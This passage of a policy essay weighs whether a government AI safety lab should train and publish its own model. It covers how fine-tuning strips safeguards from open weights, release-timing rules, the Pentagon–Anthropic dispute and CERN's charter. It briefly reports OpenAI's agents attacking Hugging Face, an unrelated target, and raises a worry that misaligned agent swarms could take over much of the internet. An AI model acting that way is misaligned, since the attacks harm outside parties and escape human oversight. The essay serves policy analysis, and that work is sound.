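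### What the lab could not take back

Once the lab published the weights, it could not withdraw the model or correct it for everyone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back all the copies of a published model. If the lab fixed a flaw, the fix would reach only the people who chose to install it.

If the lab published its weights, it would not know who was using the model. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the breach by OpenAI's models, American frontier models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Two cases are not enough to determine which side gains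 more, and Thinking Machines concedes that the overall effect on security is uncertain.

The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-funded groups to be the main source of misuse at the frontier. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, and then less skilled users only have to download it.

A government would be held more accountable than a company for publishing its model's weights. If attackers used the model against another country, that country could accuse the government of supplying the weapon. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

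### Do safeguards survive release?

Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, just as a thief could. Tse and colleagues review research showing that a small number of examples can be enough, and that further training can weaken the safeguards even when no one intends it to. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead, and more training brings it back. Researchers are working on safeguards meant to resist tampering, but these have not yet held up reliably.

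Before releasing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines tried to remove their safeguards by training versions that complied with harmful requests. It tested these versions on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did no better than open-weight models that people could already download, so the company published the weights. The models were safe to release because they were not very capable in these areas, and the company expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

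The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, seven of whom worked at Britain's AISI, found that models trained this way resist tampering much better than models corrected afterward. But a user can still give such a model a dangerous document and ask for help with it, and researchers do not yet know which training data produce which skills. Thinking Machines says filtering might work in fields such as biology, where a meaningful share of the knowledge comes from specific findings in particular documents. It still calls this an open research question, since a capable model might work out what the developer removed. Hacking may be hard to filter out because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

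Leaving out dangerous material also conflicts with a safety lab's purpose, since its scientists may need a model with that knowledge. The lab could publish a filtered model and train a private copy on the missing material. Researchers have also tried to confine particular skills to separate parts of a model, so that a developer could leave those parts out of the published version, but only at small scale.

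Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards reveals more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. A lab that moved toward the frontier would therefore depend more on its safeguards, which would work only while it kept the weights private.

### Switzerland's open model

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing center and released it in September 2025. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training two models on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,800 languages, with up to 4,096 chips. The developers left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. They published the weights, the code, copies of the models from different stages of training, and the scripts for preparing the data, whereas most developers of open-weight models reveal very little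 about their data.

The larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token, which gives a total of about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is six times the limit above which Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to ban training outside their consortium, but less than the 10^25 operations that *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

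Apertus was a long way from the frontier. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes Federico Magnolfi's estimate that it was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Magnolfi had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, since his Swiss company, Artificialy, often prefers Apertus for translation. In the developers' own tests, the original 70-billion-weight model also did much worse than open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, partly because they used only public data that met their copyright rules. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS announcement of version 1.5 that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models.

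People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, though its community manager knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company. AI Singapore built on Apertus because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on and how the training worked, which they could not have learned from the weights alone.

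EPFL's launch announcement for *Apertus* presents the model as a blueprint for trustworthy public AI. The release is good evidence that a public institution can publish a whole training record, but we can learn little from it about the risks of publishing a frontier model, because stronger open-weight models were already available at the time.

### Publishing methods, or sharing with a few

The lab could keep its weights private and publish what it learns about alignment. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay about state AI programs, proposes that governments publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests, and keep secret whatever makes models more capable. If the United States found a better way to detect deception in AI systems and classified it, its rivals would keep building less safe systems, and one of them might lose control of an AI that endangers everyone.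 Publishing the method would make its rivals safer and, according to the essay, give up nothing of strategic value.

The essay then concedes that some methods, including RLHF, improve both alignment and capability. It proposes removing the details that help capability where possible and accepting a small downside where not. This concession contradicts the essay's claim that alignment methods do not help anyone build better products, since RLHF helped make ChatGPT a better product. But the proposal does not depend on that claim. A government could reasonably accept its rivals' models becoming slightly more capable in return for a lower risk that those rivals lose control of them.

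The method would have to persuade foreign scientists who distrust the lab. They could test it on an open-weight model, so the lab would not have to publish its own weights to show that the method works. Such tests would miss problems that appear only in models stronger than any the scientists could download.

The essay argues that state agencies are unlikely to publish voluntarily, so it calls for a legal requirement to publish and an independent authority, similar to NIST, to decide what counts as an alignment method. This arrangement would suit a government lab, where researchers might otherwise judge their own work too generously or security officials might classify everything.

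The lab could also give selected people access to the model. Thinking Machines describes steps that give users increasing freedom. Security teams could question the model early and fix the flaws they find. Vetted users could then train their own versions on the developer's computers, and vetted safety researchers could examine the weights. As long as the weights stay on its computers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. Meta lost control of LLaMA when it let approved researchers download the weights.

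Juijn and colleagues propose a similar division for a European public lab. Work such as interpretability research would be open to outside partners, while models above a set level of danger would stay in a more secure part of the lab. A government would probably have trouble vetting researchers from rival states, although those researchers' findings would do the most to reassure their home states.

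### Waiting until others have published

In 2019, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it released the model later that year. More recently, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, citing safety, and let selected security partners test it first. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

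Publishing the weights once freely available models are at least as capable is a more useful rule than a fixed delay. Thinking Machines used nearly the same test for Inkling. A fixed delay is simple to announce, but two weeks may be too short for one model and unnecessary for another.

Suppose the lab finishes a model in early August 2026. The table compares this hypothetical model with three real ones on a general index by the company Artificial Analysis and on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The real models' scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and their ExploitBench results are from Z.ai's own tests.

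| Model | Weights | General index | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's model | Secret | 58 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | Public | 60 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Public from late August | 60 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 61 | 76.5% |

Kimi K3 already scores higher than the lab's model on the general index, so by that measure the lab could publish its weights now. But Kimi K3 is worse at building attacks, so publishing would give hackers a capability they don't already have. The lab should wait until late August, when anyone will be able to download GLM-5.3. The rule for publishing therefore has to cover each dangerous skill separately. The lab also has to test its model without safeguards, because users can remove them.

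The lab would also have to look beyond the scores. The same article reports that when British and American testers ran Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20. A model with a middling score may therefore be much less dangerous than its score would lead the lab to expect, and a poor standard for judging whether a model that is better at attacks is safe to release.

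GLM-5.3 itself would have failed this test. It tied Kimi K3 on the general index but scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench, and Z.ai published it anyway. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks a much greater threat, though OpenAI sells a competing closed model. Under the rule, the least cautious developer decides when the lab can publish. Publishing would then add little to the danger that developer had already created, but Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up. The lab could guard against this by waiting until a public model outscored its own by more than the tests' margin of error.

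The rule could also leave the lab waiting indefinitely to publish. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called both for open-source AI and for AI that is secure and controllable. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, the lab would instead have to judge whether defenders were ready. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous once companies have used similar models to find and fix those flaws.

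How long the lab would wait depends on how close it is to the frontier. Given how far open-weight models trail at hacking, a lab level with the frontier would wait four to seven months, while one nine months behind could publish immediately. Hammond's lab might have to wait years, and would have to guard its weights the whole time.

A lab that can publish immediately also has the least reason to train a model. Juijn and colleagues conclude that if open models keep up with closed ones, a public lab should mostly build on the open ones instead of repeating the work. By training its own model, such a lab could still offer a training record, which companies rarely publish. A lab well behind the frontier could release its record along with the weights, as the Apertus team did, because the leading companies would already know most of its methods. A lab at the frontier would take a greater risk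 by publishing its record than its weights, because the record could help others train the next generation of models. It should keep the record secret until similar methods are public, even if it has already released the weights.

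## Would the model stay in the laboratory?

Even if the lab never published the model's weights, its own government would have a capable general-purpose model and could think of many uses for it. This could lead to mission creep, the gradual extension of an institution's work beyond its founding purpose. Officials might start by drafting letters with the model, and a defense ministry might eventually use it to plan operations, without anyone ever proposing that the safety lab become a military supplier.

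### How a research model finds other users

The most ordinary pressure to take the model out of the laboratory is its cost. A lab nine months behind the frontier might spend about $250 million on its training run, and a finance ministry will ask what the public got for the money. Suppose the government pays companies $20 a month for each of 500,000 officials to use a chatbot, or $120 million a year. Switching those officials to the lab's model would save enough to cover the training run in a little over two years, leaving aside the cost of running the model. A free open-weight model would save even more, so the savings are a poor reason to train a model. They are still a tempting reason to use a model the state has already paid for, especially when most of the best free ones are Chinese.

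Ministers also want a system that no foreign company or government can cut off. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes Narayan, the British AI minister, as saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." European governments grew more worried in the summer of 2026, when Washington temporarily limited access to new American models. It did so "apparently at the sole discretion of the Oval Office", according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Ministers who fear losing access to foreign models will be reluctant to keep a domestic one in the laboratory.

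The people who founded the lab may also lose power. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Britain created in 2023 and closed in 2026, the year Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Three other departments divided its work. Narayan kept his brief, but he now serves a prime minister with different priorities. Computer Weekly reports that Burnham spoke outside 10 Downing Street of "using public procurement to back British industry". A model trained at public expense would be an obvious thing for such a government to use.

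In an emergency, a government can override even a clear legal limit. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations that override most other laws, though the regulations lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them. US census officials had promised to keep people's answers confidential, but in March 1942 Congress passed a war powers act that opened the records for use in the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The confidentiality protection returned only in 1947. If hackers shut down a country's hospitals, its ministers would find it very hard to justify keeping the state's best model for finding software flaws from the defenders.

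### British plans for a national model

British proposals for a public model include outside users from the start. On October 19, 2026, the Council for Science and Technology, an independent body that advises the government, warned Narayan in a letter that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn* reports that the Council wanted Britain to keep its access to the most advanced foreign systems while developing some capability at home. It suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services. According to the Cyprus Mail, the letter also called for trials of AI in national security, health and education, and for one official to lead the policy. The government did not immediately comment, and the Council's advice to explore a model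 does not commit any funding.

George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, similarly told the Guardian that the state should not rely only on systems it cannot check or control, especially in defense, national security, infrastructure and health care. UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI* reports that he doubted Britain could match the funding of the largest AI companies and hoped instead for smaller models that the country would own and startups could use.

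Neither proposal is for a safety lab, so wide use of the resulting model would be a success. For a safety lab, wide use would be a risk, because a country with money for only one training run would probably want the same model for safety research and public use. The lab's scientists would then share the model with hospitals and ministries, which would need it to be reliable, polite and available. A scientist who wanted to train it to lie for an experiment would have to wait or make a separate copy.

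Britain has a smaller example of public resources supporting a model with defense customers. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) describes Lumen Sovereign, which the London company Cosine is training on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. The government awarded the computing time through its £500 million Sovereign AI program. In June, defense companies including BAE Systems, Babcock, Leonardo UK and Thales UK signed agreements to help design the model, as did banks, BT and the accounting firm PwC. Cosine aimed to have it ready by the end of 2026 for customers to run on their own computers with no outside connection.

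Cosine's partners want a domestic model, and many of them are defense firms. A public lab's model would attract many of the same customers. Cosine's case is not mission creep, because it is a private company that never promised to keep its model in a laboratory. The company itself also called the model "frontier" before finishing it.

### A lab that earns its living

Some supporters of a public lab want it to sell its work. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki propose a European institute with about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips across at most five sites. They argue it will have to generate revenue. Participating companies and countries would hold shares and receive dividends from commercial models, and the institute could reinvest the rest of its income or use it to reduce the cost to taxpayers.

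Reddel and Pataki also hope the institute will escape the competitive pressure on private companies, because it will serve society instead of shareholders. But an institute that pays dividends has shareholders, even if some of them are governments, and a model earns them nothing while it stays in the laboratory. In Gan's model of competing labs, a public lab stays out of the race only if it does not seek what the companies are competing for. A lab that needed customers would have a reason to release models quickly and keep up with the best ones.

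A safety lab has to be able to abort a training run or withdraw a model when it finds something alarming, and having customers would also make that harder. If hospitals depended on the model, withdrawing it would do immediate harm, so the lab would need very strong evidence of danger before it dared to act.

Revenue has one advantage for a lab that wants to stay independent, because a lab with many customers can afford to refuse one of them, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the Pentagon asked for more than the company would allow.

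### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first AI company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. Six months later the military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, reports that Anthropic then asked the military to promise not to use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input, or to spy on Americans by analyzing bulk data such as location and financial records. The military can buy such data commercially.

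The Pentagon refused and insisted that the contract permit "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on February 26 that the two limits were the only remaining disagreements. The government responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally gives to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Most of the dates below come from Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

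| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the risk designation. |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates the company under two separate laws. |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in a federal court in California and in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | The California judge temporarily blocks one designation and Trump's order. |
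| May 1 | The Pentagon has agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on classified systems. |
| August 27 | The California judge permanently strikes down that designation, finding that it violated the company's constitutional rights. |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. |
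| November 18 | The government asks them to refuse. |

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports on the government's latest filing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

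The judges disagreed mainly about motive. The California court thought the law before it required bad intent, and found none. The Washington court read the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation, and the court found that fear reasonable.

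The court also counted the maker's influence as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning would apply to almost any outside supplier, so a defense ministry that accepts it has a reason to want a model trained by the state.

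Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a blunter reason on CNBC on November 20. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what defense contractors do. He lists more restrictions than the two Anthropic describes, so the two sides publicly disagree about what the dispute was over.

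### What leverage remains when the state owns the model?

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business but kept its limits. A government lab in the same position would have much less to bargain with.

| Source of leverage | Anthropic in 2026 | A government lab |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Could refuse to sign | Has no contract with its owner |
| Other income | Revenue running at $47 billion a year, against a contract of up to $200 million | Usually depends on the state for its budget |
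| Courts | Won one case and lost another, with a rehearing request pending | Usually cannot sue its own government |
| Public opinion | Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order | Officials need permission to speak, and secrecy laws may silence them |
| The model's own refusals | Trained Claude to refuse some requests | The state can order retraining or give the weights to another agency |

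American public employees have particularly weak protection if they object. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* that the First Amendment does not protect what they say as part of their official duties. The California judge struck down Hegseth's designation partly because the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but a lab director who wrote the same objections in a memo could not make that argument.

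Some people would welcome the change because they agree with the Pentagon's side that elected governments and their laws, not a company's terms of use, should set the limits on military force. A public lab's limits could come from a legislature, which would give them more legitimacy than a clause that a chief executive can rewrite. But current law allows some of what Anthropic tried to prevent, including the analysis of personal data that the government has bought. Congress or Parliament would have to expressly forbid such uses of the lab's model, because a rule allowing every lawful use would leave the lab with no limits beyond existing law.

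Private companies' leverage also had limits. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other suppliers, though Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, mentions reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Claude when Hegseth announced the six-month transition. Seventeen former national security officials warned the Washington court in October that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines among them.

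The American military would have little use for a general model nine months behind the frontier, because eight companies supply it with newer ones. It would be more interested in a specialized model. The former officials point out that the Pentagon still wanted Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, after it had blacklisted the company that made it. A safety lab that gave a model extra training in hacking would have a similar model. Britain has fewer alternatives, so its defense ministry might want even an ordinary model from a public lab. Any military use would also make it harder to convince rivals that the lab was civilian.

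### Who would be in charge?

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". The Hindustan Times reports that it answers directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who heads it
- Emil Michael of the Pentagon
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
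- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets personnel policy for the civil service

Michael negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon before the talks collapsed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Force's main task is to keep America ahead in AI. It is too new to judge by its actions, and it has no published authority over a safety lab, since the United States has no such lab with its own model. But if Washington founded one, the officials coordinating AI policy would include the head of the intelligence agencies and the man who argued for unrestricted military use of Claude, which would make it difficult to follow Leitenberg's advice to keep intelligence agencies out of biodefense.

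A government can redirect a safety body quickly, as the existing institutes show. Britain's began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. When it made the last change, the government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on freedom of speech. It also set up a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and planned closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

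The institute continued its testing and alignment research after its name changed. But if it had its own model, the defense and police ministries would now be close partners and possible users.

The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific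 questions about the center.

The center had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

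A lab that trains its own frontier model needs hundreds of millions of dollars and strong political support, so it would depend on the people most able to redirect it. The government changed the name, leadership and publishing habits of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with no public sign of resistance. This is only weak evidence about how such a lab would fare, because the center is tiny and has never owned a frontier model. But a lab with valuable weights would give officials a stronger reason to interfere.

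### The Manhattan Project after Germany

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He thought the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Germany from using one. By his own account, written four decades later, he was shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

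Few others even considered leaving. Rotblat recalled that the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure put no pressure on them.

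The planners had changed their aims before Germany surrendered in May 1945. In May 1943 the committee in charge of the project was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target. The first test took place ten weeks after the surrender. Money also mattered. In the spring of 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who opposed using the bomb on Japan, met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard remembered Byrnes asking how Congress could be persuaded to fund atomic research if it saw no results for what it had already spent. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman, who did not see it before the bombing.

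The comparison with a safety lab is loose. The Manhattan Project was a weapons program from the start, and the United States was still at war with Japan when the German threat ended. But a safety lab's model project could also outlast its original purpose. If Britain had started building its own model in 2026 because it feared losing access to American ones, that reason would have weakened in October, when its testers got at least some of their access back. By then the government would have had a data center, a staff and a half-trained model, and few people would have argued for shutting the project down.

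Resignations have more effect when the people who resign can explain why. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes afterward, though Coxon's resignation was only one of several events that month. Like Rotblat, an engineer on a classified government project could leave but not say why.

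### Why CERN stayed civilian

In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that founded CERN. Under Article II, the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. CERN has not become a weapons center in the more than 70 years since.

The convention's wording deserves only part of the credit for keeping CERN out of military work. No defense ministry needed CERN badly enough to fight over the rule. Its founders chose to build particle accelerators rather than reactors, which had obvious industrial and military uses, and a proton beam for studying the structure of matter is of little help to an army. Members that wanted nuclear weapons could also develop them elsewhere. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, before it signed the convention, and France built its own at national laboratories.

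The rule would also be hard to change, because every member state must accept an amendment, and the founders included neutral Sweden and Switzerland as well as communist Yugoslavia. If each government independently had an even chance of wanting to drop the rule, three governments would all agree one time in eight, and twelve would agree about once in 4,000. Real governments influence one another, and a shared enemy could persuade all of them at once, so a group of military allies would provide less protection than in this example.

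The European Space Agency shows how an organization founded for peaceful work can come to serve military users when its technology is useful to armies. Its convention, signed in 1975, limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and its members include neutral states. Over time, the members came to read "peaceful" as allowing military uses that are not aggressive. In November 2025, their ministers backed a program of satellites for defense as well as civilian users, without having to amend the convention.

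Ministries could use a frontier model the day after training ended, which makes it much more like a satellite than a proton beam. Publishing protects CERN because a military gains no special advantage from results everybody can read, and a lab that kept its weights secret would lose that protection. An international lab could still copy CERN's amendment rule and its mix of allied and neutral members. If a national lab copied the wording, a single parliament could repeal it.

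### What the law could do

A charter is most useful if it restricts actions that auditors can check. A rule limiting the model to "research purposes only" would let a defense ministry call its use a research partnership. A charter could instead forbid copying the weights to a computer outside the lab, name the people who may query the model, and require the lab to publish the number of requests it receives from each ministry. It could also require a vote of the legislature for any exception and make every exception expire. Emergency powers might still override these rules, but ministers would have to invoke them openly and return to the legislature for approval.

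Separate funding would help the lab refuse small requests. A ten-year grant paid in advance gives a ministry less to threaten the lab with than an annual budget does, but it does not protect a lab that will need a much larger grant for its next training run. The Alan Turing Institute is legally an independent charity with its own board, but the government did not have to alter its charter to change its direction. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chair that it should concentrate on defense and national security, and suggested that its long-term funding could depend on the changes. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September.

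An outside board has the same weakness if the government appoints its members and can dismiss them. It would be stronger if universities, courts or other countries chose some of the members, and if the board had to approve any transfer of the weights out of the laboratory. A board that only gives advice would probably learn of a transfer only after it had happened.

The lab's own choices may protect it as well as the law does. A lab that trains small models, or models that deliberately misbehave, has little that a ministry would want. Deleting dangerous models after each experiment would guard against theft, and it would also force an official who wanted one to order a new training run, which takes time and leaves a record. A long lag would reduce the temptation too, but it would defeat the purpose of a lab like Hammond's.

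### Should some public use be welcome?

Some use of the model outside the lab would be desirable. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two British pilot projects using frontier AI have helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. A public lab whose model was good at such work would have a strong duty to offer it. Its scientists would also learn from ordinary users, who put models in situations that test designers don't think of. A hospital or court might reasonably prefer a model if public scientists had examined its whole training record.

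However, ministries can already get most of these benefits from commercial or open-weight models. Using the lab's model would justify the extra pressure on the lab only if the model were better in some way that matters, such as having a cleaner training record or stronger evidence about its failures.

If the model was used outside the laboratory, for example in hospitals, the government could have a separate public body run it. The lab would hand over a finished model after independent tests, and the other body would operate it, answer complaints and pay the running costs. The lab's budget would then not depend on how many people used the model, and it could train the next one without asking hospitals for permission. This arrangement would cost more, and the operator would still press the lab for better models, much as a product team does inside a company. It would also put a copy of the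 weights outside the lab, so the government should use it only for models that have no special training in dangerous skills and are no stronger than those people can already download.

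## Is the state's case for training better than a safety-focused company's?

A month before Hogarth described his Island, Anthropic published a similar argument for a private company. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why people who fear advanced AI might still build it. The table breaks the argument into five premises and gives a version of each for a state.

| | Company's premise | State's version | Does it change? |
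|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI may equal people at most intellectual tasks within about ten years, and nobody knows how to make such systems behave reliably well. | The same | No |
| 2 | Some of the worst problems may appear only in frontier models, so safety researchers have to work on those models. | The same | No |
| 3 | An API does not give researchers enough access, so they have to build the models themselves. | A state can order companies to give its scientists access to the weights. | Yes |
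| 4 | Other developers will build frontier models anyway. | A state can stop developers at home but not abroad. | Partly |
| 5 | A careful developer does more good by spreading safe practices than harm by speeding up the race. | A state can impose safe practices by law, but its model may alarm rivals more than a company's would. | Yes |

Anthropic concluded that a careful developer should build frontier models. A state can accept everything Anthropic wrote about the danger and still study such models without building one, by requiring companies to give it access to theirs.

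Anthropic gave four reasons why small models were not enough. Serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

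Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer AI to develop over centuries but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Its chief executive was blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The premise that others will build AI anyway is hard to test, because an extra competitor changes what they do, and nobody can observe how fast they would have gone without it.

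### Anthropic's record

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also kept most of its capability research unpublished because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

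Anthropic's later models did advance the frontier. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, and, according to the critic, never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Anthropic did not promise in the 2023 document to stay behind the frontier, and warned there that too much caution would leave careful researchers with models far from it. The criticism therefore depends on what people understood Anthropic's leaders to mean.

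Anthropic's written commitments are easier to check. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to develop models above a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had first justified building the models on the grounds that others would build them anyway, and it now used the same argument to justify continuing.

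Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He worried that a more capable swarm of agents, equally misaligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and he asked governments to require other companies to do the same.

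Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive or manipulate people significantly, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is awkward for Anthropic, which argued in 2023 that safety researchers urgently needed frontier models. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's early years at the frontier probably did more for its position in the industry than for alignment research. He could reply that the company had to be there early to have strong models and experienced staff now. That argument is weaker for a government, which can demand access to current models without having built the earlier ones.

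### The "race to the top" and its critics

Anthropic's main defense is that its example improves other companies, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

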